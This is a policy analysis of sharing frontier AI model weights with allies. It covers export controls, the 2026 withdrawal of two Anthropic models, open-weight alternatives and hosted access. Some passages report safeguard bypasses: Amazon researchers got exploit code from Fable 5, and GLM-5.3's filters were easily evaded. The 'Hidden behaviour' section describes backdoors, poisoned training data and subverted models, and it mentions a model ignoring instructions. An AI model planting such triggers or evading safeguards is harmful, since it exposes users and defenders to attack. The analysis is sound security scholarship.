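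Model weights lose value as they age, which narrows the gap. If a theft captures on average half of the model's original advantage, the expected loss falls to 2.5 units. Codebreaking is also more like weights than most secrets are, because one leak can end all of its value. An enemy who learns that a code is broken can change it and stop the flow of intelligence at once, whereas a developer whose weights are stolen can still use them. Britain and the United States shared their codebreaking despite this risk, so the risk of a total loss is not by itself a reason to refuse to share.

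But both countries contributed to that exchange. Their agencies compared plans so that they would not duplicate work, and each received messages that it could not have intercepted alone. A partner that only ran a finished model would not give its supplier these benefits.

Weights also differ from intelligence because an ally can benefit from a model without holding a copy, whereas a secret report is useful only to someone who knows its contents. The risk of sharing a copy should therefore be weighed only against what the copy adds to hosted inference. Suppose a partner's use of the model is worth 10 units a year to the alliance with a local copy and 8 with hosted inference. The copy adds 2 units, which is less than the expected loss of 2.5, even though the model as a whole is worth far more than that loss. But if the partner needs the model on a network with no outside connection, hosted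 inference is worth nothing for that purpose, and the full 10 units count in favour of the copy.

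## How have export controls treated allies, from machine tools to model weights?

Security rules like those of the Five Eyes and NATO govern how a partner handles a secret after receiving it. Export controls are laws that apply earlier, when a government decides what may leave the country and who may receive it. A company needs a licence to send a controlled item abroad unless an exception applies. The traditional items are physical goods with both civilian and military uses, such as machine tools, lasers and aircraft electronics, which officials can stop at a port. Model weights can be sent over a network, and hosted inference lets foreigners use a model without its weights leaving the country.

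In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs these controls under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as goods. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. A British engineer on a temporary visa at a Californian laboratory could therefore need a licence to handle controlled weights that never leave the building.

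Between January 2025 and June 2026, American policy went from letting companies in a named group of allies hold closed weights to barring every foreign national from even using two closed models.

### Eighteen favoured allies

In January 2025, in the last days of President Biden's term, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first American control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO. The rule added entry 4E091 to the control list for the weights of the most advanced closed models. It did not cover weights that anyone could download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

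The rule sorted countries into three groups, with 18 American allies in the top group, according to Orrick's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items and AI Model Weights* (2025). The details in the table come from Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

| Group | Advanced AI chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
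|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies | Almost no restrictions | Companies with headquarters there could receive them, under strict cybersecurity standards |
| Middle group, including India, Israel and Poland | The equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country for 2025–27, or twice that with a government agreement | Companies with headquarters there could not receive them |
| Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Already banned | Nobody could store them there |

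For companies in the top group, this came close to a general permission to hold closed American weights. They needed no individual licence, so no official in Washington would have assessed the risk that each new copy added. The cybersecurity standards were the main safeguard, but they did not limit the number of holders. If each of the 18 allies had one holder with a 3 per cent yearly chance of a breach, and attackers tried them all, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 42 per cent.

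The list of allies was also a poor guide to where weights would be safe. Poland and Portugal belong to NATO and receive its secrets, but neither was in the top group. The Carnegie analysts wanted to add both, along with Israel, Switzerland and the rest of the European Union, because they posed little risk of smuggling or bad governance and because leaving them out was diplomatically costly. These tests make sense for chips, which usually reach China with the help of someone in the supply chain. They are less useful for weights, because a hacker can steal weights from an honest owner, and a country that is good at stopping smuggling can still have contractors with weak passwords.

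One limit on chips could have increased the number of places holding weights. An approved American cloud company could put up to 25 per cent of its AI computing power in the middle group, but no more than 7 per cent in any one country. To use the whole allowance, a company would have had to spread it over at least four countries. Spreading closed models over more sites could have given attackers more targets. The Carnegie Endowment recommended dropping the 7 per cent limit for a different reason, which was that it added little to the rule's other protections.

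The rule also gave countries outside the top group little reason to improve their security. They could negotiate for more chips, but the rule described no way to join the top group. A government is more likely to start years of security reforms, as Japan did, if it knows what it will get in return. The Carnegie analysts proposed explicitly including promotion in any negotiation, while keeping the exact terms vague to preserve American bargaining power. That vagueness would make it harder for a partner to plan.

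#### The repeal

The top group never got to use the arrangement. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". BIS planned to formalize the repeal and write a replacement but gave no date for either, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs*. The law firm Pillsbury reported that in November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release itself counted as a rule. In June 2026, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* still described the government's position as a policy of not enforcing the rule.

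Allies lost little access, since an unenforced control does not stop a developer from sending them weights. However, the security conditions attached to that access disappeared. A developer and an allied government could still write similar conditions into a contract, as Google does with its air-gapped cloud, but such terms protect the developer's interests and may not reflect the harm a theft would do to other countries.

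Before the repeal, the Carnegie analysts had considered two harsher replacements. The first was an American monopoly, with licences required for exports to every country. The analysts thought allies might retaliate, and that Japan and the Netherlands might stop helping the United States keep chip-making equipment from China. A country that withholds weights from its allies can therefore weaken other controls that it relies on them to enforce. The second was a separate bargain with each country, which would allow security terms to fit the partner but would be slow. The Biden administration took months to help arrange a single deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, and a frontier model can lose its lead in that time.

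### The executive order of June 2026

Washington's next intervention was more about what models could do than who might copy them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, this prompted Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June.

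The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to create a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a developer can give the federal government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not mention allied governments, and it rules out reading this part as authority for compulsory licensing.

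Such a review can itself create risks. The order calls for protection against hackers and disloyal insiders while officials have access. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that sensitive details about models could make federal systems a target. If officials receive the weights, rather than only querying the model on the developer's machines, the originating state's government becomes another holder, and its security matters as much as any ally's.

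Three days later Trump signed a related memorandum on AI for national security. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include shared information, joint testing and technical support. This would help an alliance, because the developer may be the least secure holder of the weights and probably cannot reach SL5 alone.

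### Two models withdrawn from the world

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters that blocked dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence, under the Project Glasswing programme. In the weeks before the launch, the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers joined Anthropic in trying to defeat Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

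Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence to export either model or provide it to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

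The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, described a bypass that made a cyber weapon usable, and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and exposed only minor, previously known flaws. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's later tests, every other model it tried could produce the same exploit, including some much less capable ones. The company had an interest in that result, but it named the models, so other researchers who have the Amazon report could repeat the test.

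The government relaxed the order in two steps. First, in a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to provide Mythos 5 to certain "trusted partners" (Reuters, via CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). The exemption covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic, but not Fable 5. Anthropic described the approved recipients as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign engineer at an approved American power company could therefore use Mythos 5 again, while Anthropic was still seeking permission for some of Glasswing's international partners.

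Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, so accounts give different dates for the end of the episode. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time. This outcome does not settle the argument, because Sacks maintained that the government had wanted a fix from the start.

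The problem was in the safeguards of a hosted service, and nobody alleged that the weights had leaked. Anthropic could correct the safeguards for every user at once. If allied governments had held their own copies, each would have had to install the new filter, and a partner that found it inconvenient could have left it out. The order would also have been much harder to carry out, because Anthropic could switch off its own machines in hours but could not have reached a copy on a disconnected network in another country.

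To allies, that speed was a threat. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. The order also contradicted the administration's own plan to get other countries to adopt American AI, according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. A company in a favoured country could have held closed weights under the Diffusion Rule, but under the June order that country's officials could not even use Fable 5 to summarise a document.

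Nationality is also a crude test of who might steal or misuse a model. It would have excluded the Soviet spy Klaus Fuchs from the atomic bomb project, along with the rest of the British team, but admitted David Greenglass, an American who also spied for the Soviets. Rozenshtein adds that a ban on foreign employees could keep out some of the researchers needed to repair the model. The second letter approved an organisation and then let its foreign staff work, which is closer to how security clearances operate and less damaging to the developer.

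A future order might hurt allies more. The June withdrawal affected American customers too, which gave the government a reason to end it quickly. HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic later changed its privacy policy to let it collect information on users' citizenship. If developers learn to separate users by nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and would face less pressure at home to restore access.

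### Is an answer an export?

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately impose a licence requirement on a company with immediate effect. The government had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chip technology to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. It had never used one to cut off every foreign national in the world.

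The letter rested on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. A separate regulation allows BIS to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking capabilities make this risk plausible, but knows of no precedent for using the regulation to restrict exports to every country.

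The second ground is a legal version of the weakest-link argument. A model that thousands of British customers can use might reach Chinese intelligence through one of them. That would be a better reason to examine the customers and safeguards in each country than to treat a British ministry like an anonymous account. The letter treated them alike without explaining why.

Even if BIS could control the models, it would have to show that letting a foreigner use one is an export. There is little dispute about the weights themselves. Rozenshtein calls them the best fit for export law, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says direct access to them is probably a release of technology. But someone using a hosted model never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

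#### The case against the government

BIS's past positions are the best evidence that this is not an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of cloud software as outside the controls if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does not count as a release, because nothing about the technology has been revealed.

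Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026. The bill would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology, which would seem unnecessary if BIS already had that power. This is weaker evidence than the advisory opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about an existing one.

There may also be an exemption for software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. It fits Fable 5, which anyone could use, better than Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. The exemption would be harder to apply to weights, since Anthropic had let the public use the model but had never published the weights file.

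#### The case for the government

Commerce could argue that access amounts to a release because it allows distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way. The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer turns into object code that people can barely read. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, but the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. It is hard to see why they should treat the possibility of distillation more strictly.

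Distillation also takes very many questions. The risk of it could justify capping how many questions each customer may ask, or checking customers who send suspicious patterns of requests, but it does little to justify barring an allied official from asking even one.

A more promising argument is that the model's answers are the export. The regulations define technology partly as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's instructions for a cyberattack might qualify, because they could help someone use controlled hacking tools. This argument would avoid the dispute over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But it would cover only dangerous answers, and the letter applied to the models as a whole without naming any controlled item that the answers would help someone build or use.

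The legality of banning all use of Fable 5 to stop those few answers depends largely on how well its filters work, which Anthropic and the government dispute. If the model reliably refused dangerous requests, a ban on every other use would be hard to defend, but if the filters failed often, officials could argue that they had no narrower way to prevent illegal exports.

Other laws offer no easy substitute. American sanctions against Russia already restrict some cloud services, but the emergency powers behind them do not cover "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. BIS could instead add certain models to its control list. The Harvard essay described this as unlikely because the Diffusion Rule's category for weights had been abandoned, while Mayer Brown noted that BIS could use a temporary category to publish a technical threshold for all developers. With a published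 threshold, allies would at least know which models might be cut off.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The government lifted the controls a week later, which removed the immediate harm, so the courts may never settle the matter.

The American government cannot recall a copy of the weights once an ally has it. But export law applies most clearly to such copies, so officials can attach security conditions before the transfer with reasonable confidence that the law supports them. The law applies least clearly to hosted inference, which the government managed to stop in an evening.

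### The framework nobody has published

The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 4 August White House staff privately briefed selected companies on it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration decided not to publish the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about the briefings.

They told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in highly secure environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. These precautions against insiders are sound and resemble what an originating state might demand of a partner. Companies should submit models nearly ready for launch, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping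 its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026).

The Center for American Progress argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. On 26 June, two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request to a small group of partners, whose identities it had shared with officials. The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July. The think tank is strongly critical of Trump, and OpenAI's cooperation does not prove that it feared an export order. Still, any developer that refuses a request now does so knowing about the order to Anthropic. An ally negotiating for a model should assume that Washington has a say in the decision, even if no law requires its approval.

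The framework does not apply to open models, so allied governments can download and run them without waiting for the review, but so can everyone else. The protection that remains depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones in capability. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Woodward and Rogoyski report that K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of software exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the best closed models averaged about 20. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

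The closed models were tested with some safeguards switched off, so the results show what a thief might get from the weights rather than what an ordinary customer could do. On that evidence, controls on closed models still protected a considerable advantage in hacking. But Kimi K3 could already break into a weakly defended network on its own, so withholding a closed model from an ally would not keep that ability from attackers.

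It is still unclear whether the framework allows a developer to share a covered model with a foreign government. The sources who described the framework for Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) did not know which organisations would count as trusted partners, or whether any foreign government could be one. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and Britain did not respond. In October, it was still an open question whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

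The executive order suggests delayed access for allies more than a ban. It envisages access for the American government first and for "other trusted partners" afterwards, and nothing in its text excludes an ally from the second group. But allies in that group could still be worse off than before. British testers examined Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. If developers now have to finish the American review before showing a model to anyone else, the UK's AI Security Institute could receive the next model up to 30 days later and have less time to find flaws before its public release.

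## Why would an ally want its own copy?

An ally that relies on hosted inference can lose access to the model whenever the developer or the originating state stops the service, as the American government did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. A copy on the ally's own machines would keep running. It would also work without an outside connection and keep the ally's questions private. The ally could modify the model and would have more bargaining power in negotiations.

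### What a copy gives the partner

The June withdrawal lasted 18 days, according to Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026). Providers also change and retire models for ordinary commercial reasons. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists protection from such changes as a benefit of open-weight models. A private copy of a closed model would offer the same protection. A ministry that has spent months testing a model for a sensitive job has good reason to keep the exact version it tested.

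The need for a local copy is clearest in war. Hosted inference requires a working connection to the provider's data centre, and an enemy may cut or jam that connection. A warship keeping radio silence cannot send questions to a server on another continent, however reliable its ally is. The United States wants similar independence. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that it told agencies, in its June 2026 memorandum on AI for national security, to use several suppliers and keep operational control of their mission systems.

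An ally's questions to a model can be as sensitive as the answers. A defence ministry that asks how to fix a weakness in its air defences reveals the weakness, and a trade ministry may be using the model to prepare for talks with the originating state itself. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026), a former acting US commerce secretary recalls how Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance sent foreign customers looking for European providers and data centres. One early press report wrongly claimed that the National Security Agency was tapping directly into American companies' servers. The distrust outlasted that error, partly because outsiders could not check what the agency was doing. A partner running its own copy on a disconnected network would not have to rely on anyone's assurance that its questions were private.

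An ally that holds the weights can also retrain the model on its own secret reports, or remove refusals that get in the way of military work. Developers sometimes object to such uses. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence research institute RUSI, reports that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. An ally with its own copy could ignore the developer's objections, which would help the ally but create a risk for everyone else. It could also do safety research that requires direct access to the weights.

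The last benefit is bargaining power. Woodward and Rogoyski expect originating states to attach conditions to access, as the United States did when the United Arab Emirates accepted limits on technology cooperation with China. A partner with a copy could reject a new condition and keep the model it already had, but it would still need the originating state's goodwill to get the next one.

### How allies reacted to the June withdrawal

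According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron warned publicly that European governments could not depend on a model that could disappear overnight. Kerry quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, calling the withdrawal "another wake-up call" for Europe. It also alarmed the French far right, where Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, and the far left, where Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States.

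The reactions are good evidence that allies fear dependence, but weaker evidence that they want copies of American weights, since most of these politicians were calling for European technology. RUSI describes two such efforts from around the same time. The European Commission announced a technological sovereignty package, including a proposed law to expand computing capacity. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model".

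This movement began before the withdrawal. Britain had launched a £500 million investment programme for domestic AI firms in April, and Kerry counted 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects in 2026. But the withdrawal gave supporters of these projects a concrete example of what they could previously describe only as a possibility.

### Was the withdrawal aimed at allies?

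Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that the withdrawal was probably a security dispute that the government pursued with the wrong legal tool. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily for everyone, Americans included. When they decided to force a withdrawal, export law was the strongest power immediately available, but it applies to foreigners and offers no obvious way to stop an American from using an American model at home.

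The alternatives were no better suited. Emergency economic powers require a threat at least substantially from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. Christakis therefore thinks that the order focused on foreigners because of the statute, and that the US government did not plan to cut off Europe while Americans kept access.

This account of the first two weeks is convincing, though it relies on press reports of what officials wanted. It fits the return of access less well, because the first exemption went to American organisations while some of Anthropic's foreign partners were still waiting. That suggests allies may regain access later than American organisations, though it does not prove hostility.

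How an ally should respond to the risk depends on Washington's motive. If Washington acted clumsily over a real safety concern, advance notice and a faster review might prevent a repeat. If it is willing to use access to pressure allies, they have less reason to rely on its promises and more reason to want their own copy. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that Washington's action in June may have been an aberration, but argue that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works.

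A copy might not have helped much in June. Anthropic had launched the two models only three days before the order, so an ally would hardly have had time to install them. Its older models stayed online, so an ally with a copy of one would have been no better off than an ordinary customer.

Avoiding a short outage is also a weak reason to accept a permanent risk of theft. If a partner's use of a model is worth 10 units a year, a complete 18-day outage would lose it about half a unit, compared with an expected loss from theft of 2.5 units a year in the earlier example. The comparison changes if the outage comes during a war or a major cyberattack, when 18 days of access could be worth more than access for the rest of the year.

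### Woodward and Rogoyski's layered strategy

Woodward and Rogoyski, two specialists at the University of Surrey, published the fullest case for an ally having its own copy in August 2026. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defence, so a state that can lose access to them has a security problem. An ally could lose its best defensive tools while attackers kept theirs, because attackers can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary commercial accounts.

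Almost no ally can build an equivalent model. The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020, and the United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running such models. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several cheaper protections.

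| Layer | What the state does | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated guarantees | Seeks published criteria, consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies | Sudden withdrawal in peacetime |
| Local inference | Runs open-weight or licensed models at home for government and critical infrastructure | Foreign control of essential services |
| Open-weight fallback | Stores the files locally and rehearses the switch | Loss of every hosted model |
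| Regional pooling | Shares computing centres with other states | Costs too high for one country |
| Talent | Trains and keeps people who can test and adapt models | Owning systems it cannot use well |
| Basic cyber security | Patches software, protects passwords and monitors networks | The weaknesses most attackers still exploit |

They estimate that local inference costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, compared with billions for frontier training. Only the "licensed" models in the second layer might include the weights of a closed model. The strategy is therefore mainly an argument for owning the hardware and having models to run on it. An ally could follow nearly all of it without receiving a frontier developer's weights.

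Woodward and Rogoyski's main historical comparison is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe responded by paying for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the power to deny a service is enough to make even friends duplicate it, because assurances are never fully credible.

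Galileo is good evidence of why an ally might want its own system, but keeping up in AI would be harder. A navigation system does much the same job from year to year, so Europe could catch up and stay level. A frontier model may fall behind within months, and staying level means paying for one training run after another. The comparison also weakens the case for a copy, because Europe wanted a system it could maintain and replace itself, while an ally with a copy of an American model would still depend on the United States for the next one.

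### How good is the open-weight substitute?

The value of a copy of a closed model depends on how much better it is than a model the ally can download. One candidate for that comparison is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, whose weights the company released under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model in two ways. One test, ExploitBench, used 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measured how far the model got from triggering a crash towards taking control of the target. K3 scored 32 per cent, while GLM-5.2, the best earlier open-weight model, scored 24 per cent. But K3 never reached the final stage, running code of its choice on the target, which the best closed models reached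 about half the time.

The second test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave each model a foothold in the network and a limit of 100 million tokens. K3 completed an average of 17 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11 and the best American models completed 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting either kind of attack.

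These results are rough. K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from below 1 to about 45 per cent. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberately planted attack route, so it was easier to attack than a well-run real one. Testing the closed models without their outer safeguards does make the comparison fair for an ally considering a copy, because an ally with the weights could run them the same way.

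The tests measured skill at attack, whereas most allies mainly want help with defence. Woodward and Rogoyski say that sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install do not require a frontier model. K3 could probably do much of this work. An ally that wanted to find serious flaws before an enemy did would lose more by not having the closed models.

Open models are an even better substitute for general work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged K3 and the newer GLM-5.3 capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic's revenue soar.

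#### Later tests

GLM-5.3 soon became the stronger open-weight choice for cyber work. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete exploits without human help. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker, but testers without that interest also found it strong. The security firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, a serious fault in a system with access to a ministry's network.

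Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3 with closed frontier models. AISI's estimate of four to seven months was for earlier models, and was down from six to ten months in 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so Epoch AI's higher estimate does not necessarily mean that the gap has widened again.

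But a model can succeed where one only a few months older fails. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder network, with stronger security and no planted attack route. The two new OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An ally that needs this level of ability cannot yet rely on an open-weight substitute.

### Would refusal make the alliance safer?

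An ally that cannot get the weights will look for alternatives. Rasser warns that every unpredictable interruption pushes governments and companies towards Chinese models, and RUSI expects exclusion to encourage allies to develop their own models and use open-weight ones. Refusing to share the weights may replace one risk with another if the excluded ally ends up with a powerful model that it guards badly.

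Suppose a partner given a copy of the frontier model would have a 5 per cent chance each year of losing it to a thief. A partner refused a copy is more likely to build its own model, which a thief might steal instead. The risk created by refusal is the increase in the chance that the partner builds a model, multiplied by the chance that the model is stolen and by its value to a thief as a share of the frontier model's. If the increase is 50 percentage points, the chance of theft is 20 per cent and the model is worth 50 per cent as much, that risk is also 5 per cent, so refusal doesn't reduce the overall risk. If the increase is only 25 percentage points, the risk from refusal is 2.5 per cent, half the risk from sharing.

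The real figures are probably more favourable to refusal. An ally that adopts an open-weight model gives a thief almost nothing new to steal, except any secrets it trains into its own version. A domestic model no better than the best open one is worth little more to a thief. Woodward and Rogoyski see no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability. Sharing also might not stop a domestic programme, since Britain began investing while its users still had access to American models, and a copy of one model would not guarantee access to later ones.

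The objection would be stronger if a group of allies jointly built a model close to the frontier. The European Union plans four or five computing centres with about 100,000 AI chips each. If the EU produced such a model there, thieves would have another developer to attack, and its security might be no better than that of the American companies.

Refusal also creates problems unrelated to stolen weights. An originating state cannot set security rules for a model it did not supply. In Anthropic's tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, so an agency that adopts the model has to supply its own controls. Rasser points out that widespread use of Chinese models would also give their makers more influence over technical standards. These problems are good reasons to offer allies an attractive alternative, but a hosted service they trusted could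 address many of them without another copy of the weights.

### What a copy cannot guarantee

A copy cannot be switched off from abroad, but it immediately starts to fall behind newer models. About five months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6, AISI reported that two newer models had solved the Zero Energy test that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. An ally that had received the older weights in the summer would still have had a useful system, but its defenders would have been working with an outdated one. To keep up, it would need regular new copies, which the originating state could stop sending at any time.

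The ally also needs chips to run its copy. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerators for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Even the European Union's planned centres would use imported chips. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in an index that Woodward and Rogoyski cite have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Installed chips give better protection than a hosted service because they keep working after an export order. But a country at war may be unable to replace chips it loses, and the site that houses them becomes a target.

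#### Hidden behaviour

A supplied model may also contain behaviour the ally doesn't know about. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve an attacker. A simple form of subversion is a backdoor: the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger phrase, then does something harmful, such as writing insecure code. In a more advanced form, the model would pursue the attacker's aims without a trigger, though Banerjee and Aarne think current models are not capable enough to do this.

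People outside the developer and its government can also tamper with a model. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for training, and the text later let users get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Kimi K3 is more than 200 times larger than the biggest of these, so the figure may not apply to it. But a separate study of 24 models found that larger models learned harmful behaviour more quickly from small amounts of poisoned data.

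Disconnecting the machines stops a subverted model from sending secrets to whoever subverted it, but the model can still write flawed software or underestimate an enemy's strength. An enemy that knew the trigger for this behavior could put it in a message it expected the ally to intercept, and the ally's analysts would then feed the message to the model.

An ally that holds the weights can examine them for suspicious patterns, which an ally using a hosted model cannot do. But it cannot see how the developer collected the training data or protected its systems unless the developer opens its records. Banerjee and Aarne describe the available defences as significantly underdeveloped, including tests of a model's behaviour, analysis of its weights and live monitoring. An ally could have a model from an unrelated developer check the code that the first model writes. That would be less useful for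 intelligence assessments, where two uncompromised models may disagree and there may be no quick way to tell which is right.

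## Can allies use a model that stays in its developer's hands?

Much of what an ally wants from a frontier model is its output, such as translations, summaries or a list of flaws in the ally's software. Hosted inference provides this without giving the ally a copy of the weights that could be stolen. However, someone else can switch the service off, and the ally can't use it on a network with no outside connection. For work on connected networks, the arrangement's safety depends on what a thief could still take from a careless ally that has no weights.

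### From request to reply

Suppose an analyst at an allied defence ministry wants a model to check some software for flaws. On a typical hosted service, the request goes through six steps:

1. The analyst logs in to the ministry's system, which attaches an API key to the request. The key is a long secret string that tells the provider which customer is asking.
2. The provider checks that the key is valid, that the account may use this model and that it has not exceeded its quota.
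3. A filter, often a smaller AI model, examines the request for signs of misuse and can block it.
4. The request reaches the machines that hold the weights, and the model writes an answer one token at a time.
5. Another filter checks the answer. The provider logs the account, the time, the amount of text and, unless the contract forbids it, the text itself.
6. The answer travels back to the ministry over an encrypted connection.

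Only text passes between the ministry and the provider, and the weights never leave the provider's machines. A 1,000-token answer is about four kilobytes, while the weights are a terabyte or more.

Shevlane (2022) named this kind of controlled access in *Structured Access*, which starts from the idea that a model is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy the file, and they can also run it on a suitable computer to do useful work. A developer can therefore let others use the model for certain purposes without giving them the file.

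Releasing only part of the information about a model works badly, because a user then knows either too little to run it or enough to run it for any purpose. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot called DialoGPT but left out the code that generated its replies, because they worried the replies might be offensive. Users could not run the chatbot until they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it.

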